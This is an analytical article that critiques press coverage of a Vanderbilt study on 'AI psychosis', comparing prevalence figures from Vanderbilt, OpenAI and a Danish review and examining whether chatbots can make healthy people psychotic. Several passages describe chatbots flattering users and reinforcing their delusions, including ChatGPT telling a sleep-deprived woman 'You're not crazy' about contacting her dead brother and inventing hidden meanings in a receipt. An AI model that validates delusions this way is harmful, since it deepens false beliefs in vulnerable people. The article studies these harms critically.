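Lishchuk's N+1 article has the same three errors: 63.4% for amplifiers, 4.6% for co-authors and one co-author case. He published it at 18:00 on the day the study came out, so he may have worked from an advance copy that the journal gave to journalists, with mistakes that the editors later corrected. There is some evidence against this. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers' June preprint, already gave 64.3% for amplifiers in its abstract, and Psychiatric News reported 64% on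 the same day as N+1. Or somebody may have misread the researchers' table, where the row for co-authors, with a zero, is directly above the row for "None", with one patient.

Both Russian outlets also mention "AI-induced psychosis" and "psychosis because of a chatbot" as alternative names, in the same order, though neither name is in the Vanderbilt paper. Their shared references to harmful narratives, distorted ideas and previously healthy people are less significant, because these are direct translations of the researchers' English, and two translators working separately could easily have chosen the same Russian words.

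Kommersant and N+1 are unlikely to have made the same three mistakes independently. Kommersant may have used N+1's article, or both may have used a third text. Kommersant must also have had another source, because it reported the researchers' comparison with OpenAI's figures, which N+1 did not mention. Kommersant printed the number of patients beside each percentage, so an editor could have caught the wrong percentages by dividing the patient numbers by 28.

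### Was it the first large study?

Kommersant called the Vanderbilt paper the first large-scale study of AI psychosis and said earlier evidence had been limited to individual clinical cases.

The Danish review of clinical notes came first. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) posted *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* as a preprint in November 2025, almost a year before Kommersant's article, and Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica later published it. Aarhus University announced the review in *New research*, and PsyPost covered it in February 2026. Bergson and colleagues mention it in the second sentence of their paper.

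In the Danish study, which was also large, Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use might have been harmful, ten more than in the AI psychosis group at Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt had four times as many patients to search, so Kommersant could have called the Vanderbilt study the larger of the two. The Danish study was also broader, since it included harm to patients with other conditions, such as eating disorders.

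In its summary, Kommersant made a slightly different claim, that American psychiatrists had described cases of AI psychosis in detail for the first time. This is also wrong, because several doctors had already published detailed reports on single patients. The Vanderbilt researchers cite one of these reports, a 2025 article by Joseph Pierre and colleagues about a case of new-onset psychosis. They do not describe any of their own 28 patients individually.

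Kommersant could have made a narrower claim. The Danish team could not publish details of its cases because readers might have recognised the patients, and it did not sort them by the role the chatbot had played. The Vanderbilt researchers sorted theirs and compared them with other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. This comparison is the main new part of the study.

Like Kommersant, Psychiatric News left out the Danish review, writing that existing evidence was limited to individual case reports or simulated exchanges. Lishchuk was a little more careful, writing that the evidence was "mainly" limited to such sources. He named Østergaard as the psychiatrist who first drew attention to the problem but didn't mention Østergaard's study.

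### How did the other outlets frame it?

Psychiatric News, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association, and N+1 both reported the study on the day it came out. Two weeks later, the psychology news site PsyPost published Dolan's (2026) *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. The last report to appear was in Chinese, Liu Xia's (2026) *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* ("Interaction with AI may worsen symptoms in first-episode psychosis patients"), published in Science and Technology Daily on 28 October. People's Daily Online and the Shanghai news site The Paper republished it, and the portal Sina carried The Paper's copy the next morning.

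| Outlet | Headline | Main point of the opening | Wording about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kommersant, 12 October | "The bot will forgive" | More than half the sample had psychotic symptoms for the first time after talking to AI | Talking to AI "can cause" AI psychosis |
| N+1, 7 October | "Patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time" | Most cases were first episodes, and chatbots mostly amplified symptoms | Chatbot use "worsened" symptoms |
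| Psychiatric News, 7 October | "AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode" | The condition is rare but most common in first-episode patients | "AI-induced psychosis" |
| PsyPost, 23 October | "“AI psychosis” appears rare but real" (first part) | Chatbots go together with worse symptoms in a small fraction of patients | "Associated with" |
| The Paper, 29 October | "Interaction with AI may worsen symptoms in first-episode psychosis patients" | Psychosis triggered by AI is rare, but chatbots may worsen symptoms in vulnerable people | "Triggered" at first; later, the study does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis |

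Kommersant's headline is the only one that doesn't contain a finding. The article's subject first becomes clear in the line below, which is the strongest causal statement in the table. Someone who read only the headline, that line and the summary would believe that chatbots make people psychotic and that American doctors had watched this happen to most of their sample. The summary includes the Russian psychiatrist's assurance that AI can't turn a healthy person into a paranoiac, but doesn't explain how this fits with the sentence before it.

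N+1's readers would get a much better idea of the study. Lishchuk explained that the researchers had searched for keywords and kept only patients with a psychotic disorder. He described the three groups, identifying two of them as comparison groups, and noted that AI psychosis is not an officially recognised diagnosis. But his readers would still mistakenly believe that the study was about hospital admissions and that one patient had developed a harmful story together with a chatbot. In the last paragraph, he wrote that AI psychosis often "becomes" a patient's first psychotic episode, which makes it sound like a separate illness that starts the psychosis.

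Psychiatric News is written for people who treat such patients, so its wording matters more. Its first sentence used the term "AI-induced psychosis", although the article later defined the condition as psychosis "linked with" chatbot use and reported that the chatbot was rarely a catalyst. A psychiatrist who read only the opening would think the study had shown that chatbots induce psychosis.

Its headline is also ambiguous. It is correct for the 73 patients, among whom AI psychosis was more common in those having a first episode (17 of 28) than in the others (11 of 45). But a psychiatrist might take it to mean that first-episode patients in general have a higher risk, which the study did not measure. The ambiguity began with Bergson and colleagues, who use a similar phrase in their discussion.

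Psychiatric News compared the share of first episodes in the AI psychosis group only with the share in the group with AI-related psychotic content. It oddly left out the neutral group, although the difference from that group is larger and has stronger statistical support.

Dolan's wording for PsyPost was the most cautious. He put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks and wrote that chatbots "are associated with" worsening symptoms. But his headline resembles the preprint's phrase "infrequent but real", which the researchers had dropped by the journal version. The headline would make readers think the study had settled whether AI psychosis exists, when the researchers had decided in advance what to count as AI psychosis and then searched the notes for it.

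The Chinese report has the most accurate account of the chatbots' roles. Liu wrote that the chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of cases, an object in 21%, a catalyst in about 11% and a co-author in none, and that one patient fitted none of the categories. This agrees with the paper on the point that both Russian outlets got wrong. The report also describes the earlier evidence better than the others do, because Liu included preliminary observational studies, and the Danish review was one.

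Liu's opening is less careful because it describes psychosis as "triggered" (引发) by AI, which implies a causal claim that Liu later says the researchers did not make. Still, a reader who finished the article would believe that chatbots might make things worse for people who are already developing psychosis, which is close to what the researchers concluded. Liu did not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4o or any other product, so the reader would not learn which chatbots the patients had used.

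### Who was quoted, and which limitations were mentioned?

Psychiatric News interviewed Julia Sheffield of the Vanderbilt team. N+1 and the Chinese report quoted nobody. Kommersant sought comment from an outside psychiatrist and from Yandex's chatbot, Alisa AI. Consulting an outside psychiatrist is usually good practice, because researchers seldom volunteer the weaknesses of their own work to a reporter.

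Psychiatric News was the only one of these four outlets to explicitly list limitations of the study. It named the single hospital and the unvalidated rating system, but didn't mention that clinicians may not have asked all patients about AI equally. It also left out that the study cannot establish causation, even though it used the term "AI-induced". Liu made clear that the researchers had not claimed to show a cause, but listed no other weaknesses.

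N+1 mentioned none of the study's limitations, and neither did Kommersant in its explainer, its news item or its main article's account of the research. Russian readers who relied on these two outlets would not have been told that the findings came from notes at one American hospital, where clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots.

N+1, Psychiatric News, PsyPost and the Chinese report all said in the first paragraph that such cases are rare or make up a small share of patients. Kommersant opened with "more than half" and gave the figure of 0.013% further down, in a list of findings.

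## How common is AI psychosis, and does OpenAI's figure support the estimate?

Nobody knows how common AI psychosis is. The Vanderbilt figure is 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%, or about one in 7,700), but it counts only cases that clinicians noticed and recorded. Kommersant wrote that this figure echoes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity is a coincidence, because one is a percentage of patients and the other a percentage of messages. In the same sentence, OpenAI also gave a figure of 0.07% for users, more than five times the Vanderbilt figure.

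### What OpenAI published in October 2025

The estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which describes changes in how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. OpenAI estimated that in any one week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the categories.

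Raicu, of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, pointed out that OpenAI's CEO had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. At that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week, or about one user in 1,400. The number of people may be slightly higher, since Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts the total at more than 800 million.

To find these users, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies. The one for mental health covers signs of psychosis and mania as well as weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion. A detection system then flags conversations, but OpenAI did not explain how it works or whether anyone checks what it flags.

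OpenAI warned that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages is also one in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000, and OpenAI did not correct for this, half of that 0.01% would be false alarms.

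The system must also miss some people, because a delusion about a neighbour, for instance, can sound like an ordinary complaint. OpenAI didn't publish either error rate. It called the estimates an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate for psychosis or mania. Applying the old 0.07% to 900 million users would give 630,000 people a week. That is only a guess, because the share may have changed along with the model and the users.

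### Why the two percentages can't confirm each other

The share of messages depends on how much everyone writes. If ChatGPT's healthy users sent twice as many messages, the 0.01% would fall to about 0.005% without anyone getting better. A man who writes to ChatGPT all night about his delusion might add hundreds of messages to OpenAI's count, but Vanderbilt would count him as one patient.

OpenAI also counted signs of illness whatever their cause. If a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years told ChatGPT that the police had put a chip in his tooth, he would count even if ChatGPT answered sensibly and had no effect on him. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so OpenAI would find some users with such signs even if chatbots were harmless. Bergson and colleagues counted only patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, according to the notes. They also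 required a psychotic disorder, whereas OpenAI included mania, which often occurs without psychosis.

The periods also differ, with OpenAI's user figure covering one week and Vanderbilt's more than 40 months. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6%, if they were different people every week. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would narrow this range.

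Finally, everyone counted in the Vanderbilt figure was receiving mental health care, and many may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT users, most of whom are not psychiatric patients.

If 0.07% of Vanderbilt's patients had been affected, that would have been 151 patients instead of 28. Neither this mismatch nor the match with 0.01% is evidence for or against the Vanderbilt study.

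### What did the Danish researchers find?

The earlier Danish study by Olsen and colleagues is a better comparison because they also searched clinical notes. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes their method. The Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in an area with about 1.4 million residents. Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff there wrote more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", that they got by asking ChatGPT.

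The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences.

The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to injure themselves. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to count calories obsessively. A few others had worse manic episodes, or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

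The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or finding company when they were lonely. Another 20 used them to organise practical tasks.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage OpenAI reports for weekly users. By Kommersant's reasoning, these two figures would also correspond, although 27 of the 38 patients had harms other than worsened delusions.

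| Source | Share | Of whom or what | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients at Vanderbilt | 40.5 months | Psychosis that worsened with chatbot use |
| OpenAI | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages | Not stated | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
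| Olsen and colleagues | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients in Central Denmark | Nearly three years | Any potential harm from chatbot use |
| Olsen and colleagues | 0.02% | Psychiatric patients in Central Denmark | Nearly three years | Delusions that worsened with chatbot use |

The last row, about one patient in 4,900, is the closest to Vanderbilt's one in 7,700, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Clinicians in Tennessee and Denmark therefore seem to record such cases about equally often. This doesn't make either figure a good estimate of how often the cases occur, because both studies miss any cases that clinicians didn't record.

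### Why the Vanderbilt figure is probably too low

The main reason is that clinicians often don't ask about chatbots, or don't write down the answer. In the Danish study, clinicians' notes mentioned a chatbot for only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients, about one in 430. Actual use must have been far more common. In the United States, 22% of people aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, not counting other uses, according to RAND data cited by the University of Michigan.

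If only one Danish patient in ten used a chatbot during those three years, the notes mentioned chatbot use for about 2% of the users. It would still be wrong to multiply the 38 harmed patients by fifty, because a clinician is more likely to record that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion than to record harmless use. But some harm must have gone unrecorded. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told Aarhus University that the researchers were "only seeing the tip of the iceberg", though he had no way of measuring the unrecorded cases.

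One Vanderbilt psychologist's cases also suggest that the hospital's notes are incomplete. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the psychologist had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. Bergson and colleagues found only about one case a month in the whole medical centre after May 2024. The psychologist may specialise in delusions, and some of the seven may be among the 28. But the numbers would also look like this if most of the psychologist's colleagues weren't asking patients about AI use.

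When Stephan Taylor, the psychiatry chair at the University of Michigan, commented on OpenAI's figures, he had not treated anyone whose psychosis was triggered by a chatbot. But he had only just started asking his patients about chatbots.

The estimate leaves out people who never sought psychiatric help. Many people with delusions don't think they are ill, and someone whose chatbot agrees with them has even less reason to see a doctor. Including these people would raise the number of cases, but the share of the general population affected could still be below 0.013%, since most people have no psychosis for a chatbot to worsen.

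The figure is also small because the researchers divided their 28 cases by all 215,712 patients who received mental health care. That total includes people with insomnia or mild anxiety, although only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases. The article doesn't give the number of patients with a psychotic disorder. If 5% of the 215,712 had one, the 28 cases would be about one in 385 of those patients. The total also includes people whom Vanderbilt saw only in early 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

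The share can be much higher in a narrower group. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. In two of them, chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crimes. That is about one in 15, but the figure can't be applied to psychiatric patients in general.

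### What could make the figure too high?

Clinicians may blame a chatbot for psychosis that would have worsened anyway. When a patient stops sleeping, stops taking medication and talks to ChatGPT all night, the chatbot is only the most unusual of several possible explanations. The clinician may also rely on relatives who noticed the chatbot first because they could see it on the screen.

John Torous told Harvard Gazette that media reports of AI psychosis may lack medical context, such as a family history of delusions or schizophrenia. A hospital note should contain more of this context than a newspaper article, but it can still be wrong about the cause. Østergaard thinks part of the rise in the Danish records came from staff paying more attention to the technology. He welcomes this attention because staff miss fewer cases, but it could also lead them to blame chatbots too readily.

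The six Vanderbilt patients whose delusions were about the chatbot are the most doubtful cases. Excluding them leaves 22 patients, or about one in 9,800. If half of the 28 cases were wrong, the rate would be one in 15,400. But if all 28 were right and clinicians had recorded only a tenth of the real cases, the rate would be about one in 770.

Under-recording can therefore change the estimate much more than mistaken attribution. The true share of Vanderbilt's patients is probably above 0.013%, but neither the American nor the Danish study shows by how much.

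### What would a real prevalence study need?

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. To measure it, researchers would have to ask everyone in that population, or a random sample, the same questions rather than rely on patients who happen to mention ChatGPT at an appointment.

If one person in 7,700 were affected, a survey of the general public would need about 770,000 people to find 100 cases. Starting with every new psychosis patient at several hospitals would be more practical, because a few thousand people might be enough. This would give the share of psychosis patients affected, which is more useful to a psychiatrist than the share of everyone in mental health care. To estimate the share of the public affected, researchers would still need a separate survey of people who don't seek treatment.

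The interviewers would need to find out which chatbots each patient used, how much, and what they discussed. They would also need to find out when the first symptoms appeared, preferably with help from relatives and dated chat logs. López González reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. That could help show whether the symptoms or the intensive chatbot use came first, but a study of selected patients wouldn't measure prevalence.

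The researchers would also need a definition of "worsened" that different clinicians could apply the same way. Even then, they would need to compare similar patients who did and didn't use chatbots.

OpenAI could make its figures more useful by publishing the detection system's error rates and how many different users it flags in a year. Outside clinicians could then interview a sample of consenting users, both flagged and unflagged, to find out how many were psychotic and whether ChatGPT had made them worse. It would make sense to compare the result with hospital records only after those interviews.

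## Can a chatbot make a healthy person psychotic?

Nobody has shown whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Roman Suleymanov, the Russian psychiatrist Kommersant consulted, was sure it can't. He is probably right about people who aren't vulnerable to psychosis. But many vulnerable people have never had a psychotic symptom and would call themselves healthy, so they can't tell whether his reassurance applies to them.

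### What did Suleymanov say?

Kommersant paraphrased Suleymanov's claim that a neural network cannot turn a healthy person into a paranoiac "from scratch", so the firm wording may be partly the journalist's. The newspaper quoted him directly on why chatbots are bad for people who are already vulnerable.

One of his reasons was the illusion of a living presence. John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette that he can convincingly explain to a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot really does reply. Torous thinks talking to a chatbot aloud may be riskier than typing, which fits Suleymanov's remark about humanlike voices.

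Suleymanov also complained that chatbots invent facts. He called these "AI confabulations", after the medical term for false memories that a patient sincerely believes. An invented fact can do more harm than agreeing with the user. If a man thinks his neighbours are spying on him, naming a non-existent surveillance programme adds a new detail to his theory, which "you may be right" does not.

The clinical rule he accused chatbots of breaking is neither to argue with a delusion nor to play along with it. Arguing seldom works, because the patient has usually heard the objections before and may stop trusting the doctor. If the doctor plays along, the patient has one more person confirming the belief. In practice the rule is a little looser. *Characterizing the spiral*, the review of possible mechanisms by Marc Augustin, Thomas Pollak and Hamilton Morrin, cites research showing that clinicians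 handling delusions in a crisis mostly try to find out what the patient believes and how it affects them. They sometimes question the belief, but they don't confirm it.

Suleymanov's reassurance fits badly with his reference to patients' "induced delusion" (индуцированный бред), a term that psychiatrists normally use for folie à deux. In folie à deux, someone adopts a delusion from a psychotic person close to them, often without having a psychotic disorder of their own. If chatbots could induce delusions in the same way, some of the people affected would have been healthy beforehand. Suleymanov may have used the term loosely. Augustin and colleagues accept folie à deux only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on.

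### The woman who looked for her brother in ChatGPT

Kommersant's own article contains some evidence against Suleymanov. In three cases at Vanderbilt, called catalyst cases, a chatbot set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. However, 25 of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group had a history of psychiatric medication, which leaves only three without one. Unless some of the 25 first took medication during the episode, those three must be the catalyst patients if none of the catalyst patients had taken any before.

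*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report by doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes one patient in much more detail. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old woman, had never had psychosis or mania, but she had depression, an anxiety disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate for these conditions. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but the report mentions no psychosis in the family.

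Ms. A worked in medicine and had a firm understanding of how language models work, although she had never used a chatbot. She started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

She stayed up another night with the chatbot, gave it details about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

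A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast, and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors stopped the methylphenidate, gradually reduced the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics, ending with cariprazine. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. The doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

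Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler and asked it to give her therapy. Three months after the first episode, following a flight on which she slept little, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine again and left after three days.

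This case poses a problem for Suleymanov's view because the conversation log survives. ChatGPT told a woman with no history of psychosis that she wasn't crazy, and she was in hospital within hours. Invented facts seem to have mattered less than he would expect, since companies do sell chatbots that imitate dead people. ChatGPT correctly told her that her brother could not come back, but then made the mistake of encouraging her.

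### Why the case doesn't settle the question

Sleep loss and stimulants can both trigger psychosis, and an antidepressant can trigger mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder. Pierre and colleagues think Ms. A had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. Her sleep loss is hard to separate from her chatbot use. She had already worked through one night without sleep before she opened ChatGPT, but she spent the next night talking to it. If a chatbot keeps someone awake until they become psychotic, the sleep loss is part of how the chatbot caused the harm, so it isn't a rival explanation.

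Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom may stop the drug, see whether the symptom goes away, and check whether it returns when the drug is restarted. Ms. A's psychosis returned after she resumed using ChatGPT, which would be strong evidence against the chatbot if nothing else had changed. But by then she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and lost sleep again, so nobody can tell which of these changes mattered.

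The chatbot also behaved differently the second time. ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her new delusions developed largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they also argue, citing the logs, that ChatGPT helped to form her first delusions and was not just their passive object, as a television might have been. Both could be true, since ChatGPT may have shaped the first delusion, and perhaps brought it on sooner, in a woman who could become psychotic without it.

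Early illness is another possible explanation, and doctors can easily miss it. Schizophrenia often begins with a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms before the first full episode. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the psychosis researcher Ragy Girgis describes people at this stage as having mostly attenuated delusions, weaker versions of the beliefs seen in full psychosis. Someone who half suspects that strangers are watching them may tell a chatbot but not their family or colleagues. A relative who later reads the conversation may conclude that the chatbot started the illness, because the log is the first record of it.

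Illness may even cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported on Ms. A, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), he compares this with heavy chatbot use, which may also be an early sign of an episode. A manic person sleeps little, talks a lot and wants to discuss plans in the middle of the night, when only a chatbot is available.

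Some cases must also be coincidences. Population studies suggest that very roughly one adult in 4,000 develops a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If the rate is the same among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, about 225,000 of them would do so each year. Some would have no psychiatric history, and some would have been using ChatGPT heavily just before they fell ill. Doctors would therefore see cases rather like Ms. A's even if chatbots were harmless, though her log contains more encouragement than coincidence alone would explain.

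A single case could show that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic if other explanations were ruled out. The patient would need to have slept normally, taken no relevant drugs and shown no earlier signs of illness, and the chat log would need to record the delusional belief first appearing during the conversation. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that AI use causes delusions.

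### Who counts as healthy?

Much of the dispute depends on what "healthy" means, as the history of the four chatbot roles shows. Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed the roles in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*. The article appeared in The Lancet Digital Health, although Harvard Gazette places it in The Lancet, a sister journal. Flathers is a computer scientist, and Roux, a member of a patient advisory board at Harvard, contributed a patient's perspective.

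When Torous began reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that he is comfortable calling catalyst cases very rare. He thinks they could happen and regards them as the truest form of AI psychosis, but considers them very hard to prove. Even when AI seems to be the catalyst, he said, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

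In the same interview, Torous used two different standards for a catalyst. He first said that the person must have no history of psychotic illness, which a doctor can check in the records. Later he spoke of a person who "was not likely to develop the illness". Nobody can confirm that, because most people who develop schizophrenia have no parent or sibling with it, so a clean family history proves little, and no genetic test can rule out a predisposition.

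According to Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, the published scheme classes a chatbot that worsens prodromal symptoms as an amplifier. Someone who has had vague suspicions for a month would therefore not count as healthy, even if neither they nor a doctor had thought of the suspicions as symptoms.

Ms. A is healthy by some of these standards and not by others:

| Meaning of "healthy" | Who uses it | Does it fit Ms. A? |
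|---|---|---|
| No history of psychotic illness | Torous, in his first definition | Yes |
| "Previously healthy" | Flathers, Roux and Torous; the Vanderbilt team | Unclear, since she had depression, anxiety and ADHD |
| No prodromal symptoms | The four-role scheme, as Lehrer summarises it | Unclear, since she described a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking" |
| Not likely to develop the illness | Torous, later in the interview | Probably not |
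| No risk factors or underlying vulnerability | Sarma | No |

Sarma uses the strictest standard and comes closest to Suleymanov's view. He told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone without risk factors or underlying vulnerability, but added that "we don't know for sure". According to López González, Sarma had still listed this as one of three theoretical possibilities in January 2026. The other two were that chatbot use is a symptom and that it makes an existing predisposition worse.

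By Sarma's standard, Suleymanov's claim is hard to disprove. Whenever someone becomes psychotic after using a chatbot, a psychiatrist can reply that the person must have been vulnerable. Many psychiatrists would find that reasonable, because they think psychosis results from stress acting on a vulnerability. But if the psychosis is the only evidence of the vulnerability, the claim can't be used to predict who is safe.

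Kommersant's readers probably took "healthy" to mean someone who has never had a serious mental illness. In that sense, Suleymanov's claim is too strong. A person can seem healthy for years and then become psychotic after a few nights without sleep, and a chatbot that keeps them awake and agrees with their new ideas could plausibly contribute. Suleymanov could have said that a chatbot is very unlikely to make a healthy person psychotic and that nobody has proved a case.

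### How could agreement strengthen a delusion?

*Characterizing the spiral*, by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, proposes an explanation that starts with how developers train chatbots. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, people compare its answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers train it further to produce similar answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People like to hear that they are right, so the training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The review treats this origin of sycophancy as a hypothesis, but sycophancy itself is well documented in many models.

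The chatbot also adapts its language to the user's. In one experiment, 16 language models completed existing dialogues and matched their partners in reply length and in their use of small words such as "the" and "of". An analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o found that both sides adapted, the chatbot strongly at the very start and users more slowly. People may find a reply in their own style easier to trust, but nobody has shown that closer matching makes delusions more likely.

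The content a chatbot adds to the user's ideas may matter more than its style. Augustin and colleagues call this "hyperpersonalized generation". They cite press reports about a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. A merely sycophantic reply would have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious, but this one gave him new material about people he knew.

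A chatbot will also keep discussing the same theory for as long as the user does, while a friend would eventually change the subject, argue or leave. One 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness reportedly spent more than 300 hours talking to an AI.

This only matters if the user believes the replies. Experiments show that people overestimate how accurate chatbots are and that longer explanations make them more confident in the answers, even when the answers are no better. Preliminary research by Rathje and colleagues suggests that sycophantic replies make people more certain of what they already believe. Dubois and colleagues found that chatbots are more sycophantic when users state their beliefs with more certainty and in the first person.

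Together, these two findings would form a loop. A woman writes that her phone might be bugged, and the chatbot replies that this is plausible. She then writes that she knows it is bugged, gets a more agreeable reply, and becomes even more certain. The review calls this an "amplification spiral". Glickman and Sharot have shown in experiments that a small error of judgement can grow through repeated exchanges between people and AI, and that it grows more than in exchanges between people.

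Real conversations also provide some evidence. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had delusional conversations with chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. When a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the conversation was more likely to continue. A spiral would produce this pattern, but so would people with the strongest delusions writing more and drawing more agreement. And since all 19 users had delusional conversations, we can't tell from the logs how many other people received the same flattery and stayed well.

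Most people evidently stay well. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Far more people than that encounter sycophancy, so it can't be enough on its own to cause psychosis. Augustin and colleagues accept that the spiral they describe doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected, and that a complete explanation must include the user's vulnerabilities.

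| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards agreeable answers | Sycophancy is well documented; its origin in training is a hypothesis |
| The chatbot adapts to the user's language | Good, but no demonstrated link to delusions |
| It builds new material from the user's own ideas | Press reports and chat logs |
| Agreement makes the user more certain | Preliminary experiments |
| Greater certainty draws more agreement | Some experimental evidence |
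| The loop produces a delusion | Simulations and chat logs, but no proof in patients |

The last step matters most for Suleymanov's claim. The experiments were about ordinary opinions and judgements, and becoming surer of an opinion is a long way from psychosis. Researchers have also simulated delusional conversations, but a simulated user can't fall ill. Testing the claim directly would mean spending weeks trying to make healthy volunteers delusional, which would be unethical.

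Augustin and colleagues suspect that previously healthy people may be experiencing something different from schizophrenia. They compare such cases with conspiracy beliefs and with what happens to members of cults, where nobody objects. Someone who joins a cult may come to believe extraordinary things without having a psychotic illness. If a chatbot can have a similar effect, it might leave a healthy person with a firm false belief that a psychiatrist would hesitate to call psychosis. Suleymanov could then be right about paranoiacs, and chatbots could still seriously harm healthy people.

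### What have other Russian specialists said?

Suleymanov is more categorical than the other specialists quoted in the Russian press. In ABN24's *Психиатр предупредил об опасности общения с ИИ* ("A psychiatrist has warned of the danger of talking to AI", 2026), the psychiatrist Mark Nechaev says only that chatbot use has not been proven to cause psychosis. His claim is closer to the evidence and leaves open the possibility that a causal link will be proven later.

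Suleymanov mostly blamed the chatbots' defects, while Nechaev was more concerned with how people interpret the replies. He thinks the risk arises when someone who already suspects surveillance or hidden messages takes a chatbot's agreement as objective confirmation. This matches the stage of the spiral where the user becomes more certain.

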